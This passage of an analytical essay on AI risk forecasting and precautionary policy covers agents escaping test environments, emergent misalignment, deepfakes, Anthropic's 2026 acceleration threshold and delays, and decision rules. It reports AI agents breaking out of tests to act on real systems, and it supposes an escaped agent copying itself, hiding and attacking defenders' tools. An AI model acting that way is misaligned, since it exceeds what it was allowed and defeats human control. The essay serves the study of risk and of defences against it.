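"Knew" is still too strong, because an exercise starts by assuming that the event happens and so gives no probability. IST is also judging its own framework and has an interest in showing that it works. Anyone who relied on either of the two early lists alone would have had no warning of these incidents, because Brundage and colleagues had set accidents aside and Weidinger and colleagues had excluded abilities that were years away. Both groups had sensible reasons to limit their scope, and both referred readers to other research on AI safety.

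### A kind of event and a particular event

The two descriptions of the Hugging Face incident are compatible. IST expected this kind of event, in which a capable agent gets past its limits and acts on real systems, but nobody is known to have predicted this specific incident, including its date, its target and the chain of flaws that made it possible.

A simple calculation shows how someone can be confident about one and ignorant of the other. Suppose that developers run 200 separate test environments, and that each has an independent 1% chance per year of a fault that lets an agent out. The chance of at least one escape in a year is

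1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

An escape will probably happen somewhere this year, even though the chance in any given environment is only 1%. Each engineer can correctly conclude that their own environment will probably be fine, but if they all decide on that basis not to prepare, nobody will be ready for an escape.

Someone who foresees only the general kind of event can monitor every test as it runs, cut off internet access by default and decide in advance whom to call, but needs to know the particular event to repair a specific flaw. The general precautions would have been enough to stop or shorten most of the 2026 incidents, much as generators on higher ground would have helped at Fukushima whatever the size of the wave.

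Forecasters deserve less credit for predicting a broad kind of harm, because broad predictions are more likely to be right. "AI will cause a serious security incident" was almost certain to come true, but it would not have helped a developer decide what to change. A more specific prediction, such as "Agents will escape during tests because nobody is watching the runs", is much more useful, though it could easily have been wrong.

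### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Deepfakes are realistic forgeries of a person's face or voice. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues expected fake videos in which state leaders appear to make inflammatory remarks, and propaganda tailored to voters in closely fought districts. Publicity for their work from the University of Cambridge (2018) was bolder, predicting an "unprecedented" increase in interference by bots in elections, news and social media. In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Many commentators went further and predicted a flood of deepfakes that could decide election results.

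The expected AI election forgeries appeared in 2024, but not in the expected volume. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden still won. Meta reported in December that during the year's major elections, AI content on political and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For the rest, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

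In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The reports described networks of accounts and hidden promotion rather than forged videos, so the case is closer to the 2018 warning about bots than to the later one about deepfakes.

Early papers questioned how much AI would help propagandists. Brundage and colleagues noted that propaganda does not need AI to be effective, and that it was unclear how far bots changed anyone's mind. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues questioned whether propagandists had enough reason to pay for language models when simpler methods were available. AI made false content cheaper, but propagandists already had plenty of it and lacked an audience that would believe them. Scammers benefit more from cheaper content because they profit from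 each additional victim and do not need to persuade a majority.

Perhaps the warnings prevented the harm. Meta said its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading US politicians in the month before the presidential election. That probably stopped some forgeries, but anyone determined to make one could have used another tool. Refusals by large companies therefore can't fully explain why there were so few. Fact-checkers also see mainly public posts, so they may have missed forgeries in private messages. Later elections may differ, because the tools have improved a great deal since 2024.

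### The five cases compared

| Case | Earliest warning considered here | What the warning got right | What it missed | Test in place beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and phishing | 2018 | The crime, the method and the economics | The timing | No threshold in the main company frameworks |
| Flattering chatbots | 2021 for excessive trust, 2023 for delusions | The harm and who was vulnerable | That users' own ratings would make it worse | Research only; nothing that could block a release |
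| Emergent misalignment | None known | Nothing | Everything | Tests for bad behaviour existed, but nobody knew this training called for them |
| Agents leaving tests | 2025 | The kind of event and the lack of monitoring | The targets and the exact causes | Yes for hacking ability, but without real-time monitoring of the tests |
| Election deepfakes | 2018 | That forgeries would appear | That they would be too few and too weak to decide the 2024 elections | OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 to 2025 |

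The warnings were most accurate about existing crimes that AI made easier, because forecasters could reason from what criminals already wanted. They were least accurate about how training would affect a model's behaviour, where forecasters had little theory and no human motive to reason from. Forecasters misjudged the effect on elections by inferring it directly from the technology's capabilities.

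For three of the five hazards, someone had described the danger in print before the best-known harm occurred, but no adequate check was in place to prevent it. Only emergent misalignment required a new idea. Acting on existing warnings might therefore have prevented more of this harm than better imagination would have. However, the table is biased towards this conclusion because it cannot include hazards that nobody has yet imagined.

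## Deciding before the evidence arrives

To act on those early warnings, companies or governments would have had to spend money or hold back a product before the best-known harm occurred. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues summarise the evidence for policymakers but do not recommend specific policies.

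The British philosopher David Collingridge described an older form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923, and public health experts warned about lead poisoning within two years. Firm evidence of harm at everyday levels of exposure took decades. By then carmakers had designed engines around the fuel, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

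Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and have minor consequences if they turn out to be wrong, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A bank that keeps its old payment system running for a year after switching to an AI one, for example, pays for two systems but can switch back within hours. This advice is hardest to follow when the first conclusive evidence of a hazard might be a catastrophe.

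### Five decision rules

People who have to act under this kind of uncertainty can choose among several rules, each of which risks a different mistake.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it costs | The error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | A plausible route to serious or irreversible harm | The benefits lost while a restriction lasts | Blocking something harmless |
| Safety margin | An estimate that comes within a set distance of a limit | Safeguards that start earlier than necessary | A margin smaller than the error in the estimate |
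| Staged release with monitoring | A new product whose effects in wide use are unknown | A wait for later users, and the price of monitoring | Expanding before a slow harm appears |
| Robust decision making | Several possible futures and no trusted odds | Smaller gains if everything goes well | Leaving out the future that actually occurs |
| Resilience | Dependence on something that could fail | Spare capacity that sits idle in good years | Counting on recovery from something irreversible |

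The best-known statement of precaution is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version, applied consistently, would forbid every option, because doing nothing also carries risks.

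Toxicologists commonly set limits for chemicals in food by taking the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and dividing it by 100. One factor of ten allows for differences between animals and people, and the other for differences among people. Experience with many chemicals supports those factors. AI developers have no comparable experience for judging whether a safety margin of two or 200 would be enough.

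Staged release works best for harms that appear quickly. Suppose a developer offers an agent to 1,000 firms, then 10,000, then 100,000, with three months at each stage. A fault that affects one firm in 2,000 each quarter would probably go unnoticed in the first stage but affect about five firms in the second, before the largest expansion. A loss of staff skills that takes two years to develop would appear only after all three stages had ended. Staged release also requires that the developer be able to reverse it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model once it has published the weights.

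### Choosing across several futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for situations in which nobody has reliable odds. Analysts simulate each option in many possible futures, often thousands, and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. They then study the futures in which that option fails and try to improve it.

In an invented example, a government has to decide whether companies may let AI agents make payments without a person's approval. The table gives the net benefit to the country over three years, in billions of dollars. An option's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best option for that future.

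| Option | Agents work well | Agents make many small errors | Agents fail together | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow at once | 100 | 20 | −400 | 400 |
| Allow in stages | 70 | 30 | −40 | 40 |
| Ban for three years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Allowing payments immediately is best if the agents work well, and the ban is best if they fail at the same time. A government that wanted to minimize its largest regret would allow payments in stages, while one that cared only about avoiding a loss would choose the ban.

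The government can also find out how precisely it needs to know the odds. To simplify, ignore the middle future and let q be the chance that the agents fail together. Allowing payments at once and allowing them in stages have the same expected benefit when

100(1 − q) − 400q = 70(1 − q) − 40q,

which gives a q of about 8%. The same calculation for stages and the ban gives about 64%. Stages are therefore the best of the three for any probability between 8% and 64%. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 50% could disagree strongly about the risk and still agree on what to do.

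This result depends on stages limiting the loss to $40 billion. If a gradual rollout could not contain the failure and the loss reached $4 trillion, the largest regret for stages would rise to 4,000, and stages would beat the ban only if q were below about 1.7%. An overly fearful analyst could produce the same reversal by entering too large a loss. The table also leaves out any future that nobody has imagined.

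### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe, or expect, AI capabilities advancing as much in one year as they would in two at the earlier pace. Automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and Anthropic must also think that continuing the trend would probably produce even greater acceleration.

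On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation, which bases the decision on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not believe had met the threshold. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

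Allowing for expectations makes sense because much of the evidence arrives late. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is already finished. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

A threshold with no margin can give little warning. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With a warning level of 1.8, Anthropic would have had to respond in August without first settling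 whether it had crossed the threshold.

On 5 November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent finding that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This direct evidence made the declaration more credible, but outsiders still cannot check the declaration's main basis. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, and it did not let METR publish some of its forecasts. An expectation-based rule lets a company act earlier, but also gives it more room to decide when the rule applies.

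Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. On 30 November, its chief executive announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training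 each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable.

The decisions were precautionary, but past events influenced them. In September, Amodei had pointed to the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). That incident did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Extrapolating from a small incident is better evidence than a scenario with no precedent at all, but the size of the damage and the date are still guesses.

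#### How much time the delay gained

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the length of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

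Waiting periods have a larger effect in the model because they apply to every new generation. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The delay would be this short because researchers could go on using the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so they share its assumptions and do not independently confirm each other.

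Four months is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing down. But these estimates measure only when capabilities arrive and leave out any benefit from better security and alignment, which was the purpose of the training delay. If the extra six weeks prevented someone from stealing the model, they would have been worthwhile even if capabilities arrived no later.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders would need the company's earlier schedule to answer that.

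The value of a delay also depends on what people learn during it. Suppose a company expects to gain $100 million from a product if it is safe, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and will cause a loss of $1 billion. Releasing it now has an expected value of

0.95 × $100 million − 0.05 × $1 billion = $45 million.

Waiting a year costs $10 million. If the product is dangerous, further research during the year has a probability d of revealing this in time to cancel the release. The expected value of waiting, in millions of dollars, is

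95 − 10 − 50 × (1 − d) = 35 + 50d,

so the company should wait if d is above 20%. If it would learn nothing, it would lose $10 million for no benefit.

Amodei similarly argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models show many of the relevant faults, so researchers can learn more from an extra year.

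### The dispute over acting early

Those most worried about catastrophe think Anthropic's steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He argues that the driver has to stop, and that Amodei's 14-day wait is like slowing to 85. Slowing down helps only if the driver would see the edge in time to brake, and AI developers would likewise need a clear warning early enough to respond. The comparison is less fair about the downsides of stopping, since the car has no urgent reason to arrive and no rival on the road.

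Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping AI development: authoritarian states might build the technology first, people would lose its benefits, and careful developers can build it safely. Amodei thinks one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expects it to take many years. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants developers to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

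Waiting for evidence can also serve those who profit from delay. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to postpone regulation. Officials who demand very strong proof may also neglect harms that are unfamiliar or hard to count. The problem is worse when the companies facing regulation hold most of the data. Casper and colleagues suggest that governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that developers document their models, report incidents and give independent researchers access.

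That proposal avoids much of the dilemma. If AI turns out to be safe, such rules will have created some unnecessary paperwork, and if it does not, governments will find out sooner. METR's access to Anthropic's data is a voluntary example, and without it outsiders would not have known about the factor of 1.97. But such rules do not settle what a government should do while it waits for the evidence, and they produce little evidence about hazards that nobody has thought to measure.

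Critics of precaution object that people lose benefits when governments restrict a useful technology because of speculative harm. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that innovators should generally be free to experiment unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, policies based on hypothetical worst cases prevent many of the best outcomes.

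Excessive caution can do great harm that is hard to see. After the Fukushima meltdown, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity, and coal plants supplied much of the missing electricity. A 2019 working paper by Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Nobody could identify those people individually, whereas everyone would have known about a reactor accident. Delay can also do irreversible harm to people who need the technology. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

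Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing down can gain valuable time but object when protecting existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on people and organisations than on the models, so they consider reform as important as restriction. For example, they ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing so that patients benefit from faster drug discovery.

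*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It opposes keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because a flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone who relied on it. By limiting who can build advanced AI, a strict licensing system could reduce misuse but make such widespread failures more likely.

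How strongly people favour precaution depends largely on whether they expect to be able to correct mistakes. If harms from AI will mostly be limited and visible, excessive caution will often do more harm than waiting. But waiting for proof is a poor rule if one mistake could be permanent, even when the probability is low. The Rio Declaration accordingly singles out serious or irreversible damage, but nobody can be sure in advance which AI hazards belong in that category.

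### What resilience can do about irreversible events

Resilience is the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. It is especially useful against hazards without precedent because nobody has to identify them first. An insurance company whose staff can still process claims by hand will cope better with a faulty model, a cyberattack or a power cut, even if nobody predicted the cause.

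Organisations tend to underinvest in resilience because they pay for it every year and benefit only in a crisis. A company that keeps 50 extra staff for emergencies has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and it may lose customers long before an emergency comes. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is happening faster than the ability to guard against its risks is growing.

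Recovery is possible only if enough people and institutions survive and still control the means to recover. No backup system would help after human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Resilience also normally improves through experience, as when hospitals revise their emergency plans after an outage, but an irreversible catastrophe would leave no opportunity to apply what was learned.

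Between a small failure and a permanent catastrophe, however, there may be a period when people can still intervene. Suppose an AI agent escapes and copies itself onto other computers, so that the number of infected machines doubles every six hours. Defenders can cope with up to 10,000 infected machines. Starting from one machine, they have

log₂(10,000) × 6 hours ≈ 80 hours

before the outbreak exceeds their capacity. The next table shows how two improvements would change that.

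| Preparation | Time available |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting point | 80 hours |
| Ten times the capacity to clean infected machines | 100 hours |
| Barriers between networks that halve the speed of spread | 160 hours |

Because the growth is exponential, slowing the spread gains four times as much time as a tenfold increase in clean-up capacity. Resilience that works in the first hours is therefore especially valuable against a hazard that could become permanent. But the example treats the agent like an ordinary computer worm. A capable agent might hide, change its methods or attack the tools defenders use against it, so the real period could be much shorter.

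Recovery is more feasible after a biological attack. Deaths are irreversible, but a society can limit their number by stockpiling protective masks, improving ventilation and producing vaccines faster. These measures also work against natural epidemics, so they would be useful even if no one ever misused AI to make a pathogen. They are less reliable against a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone falls ill.

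If humans lose influence gradually, there might be no emergency to respond to. Each step could be reversible when it happens, but people could slowly lose the ability to reverse it as their skills and bargaining power decline. Resilience here means keeping that ability, for example by requiring public agencies to show every year that they can still make important decisions without AI.

Governments have to rely mainly on prevention for hazards that could be irreversible, so resilience can't replace precaution. But a government has to know something about a hazard before it can tell whether recovery would be possible, and it can't know this about a hazard that nobody has imagined. It can still favour measures that slow many kinds of failure at once, such as limiting what AI agents can access and expanding their powers gradually, and accept that some of the delay will prove unnecessary.
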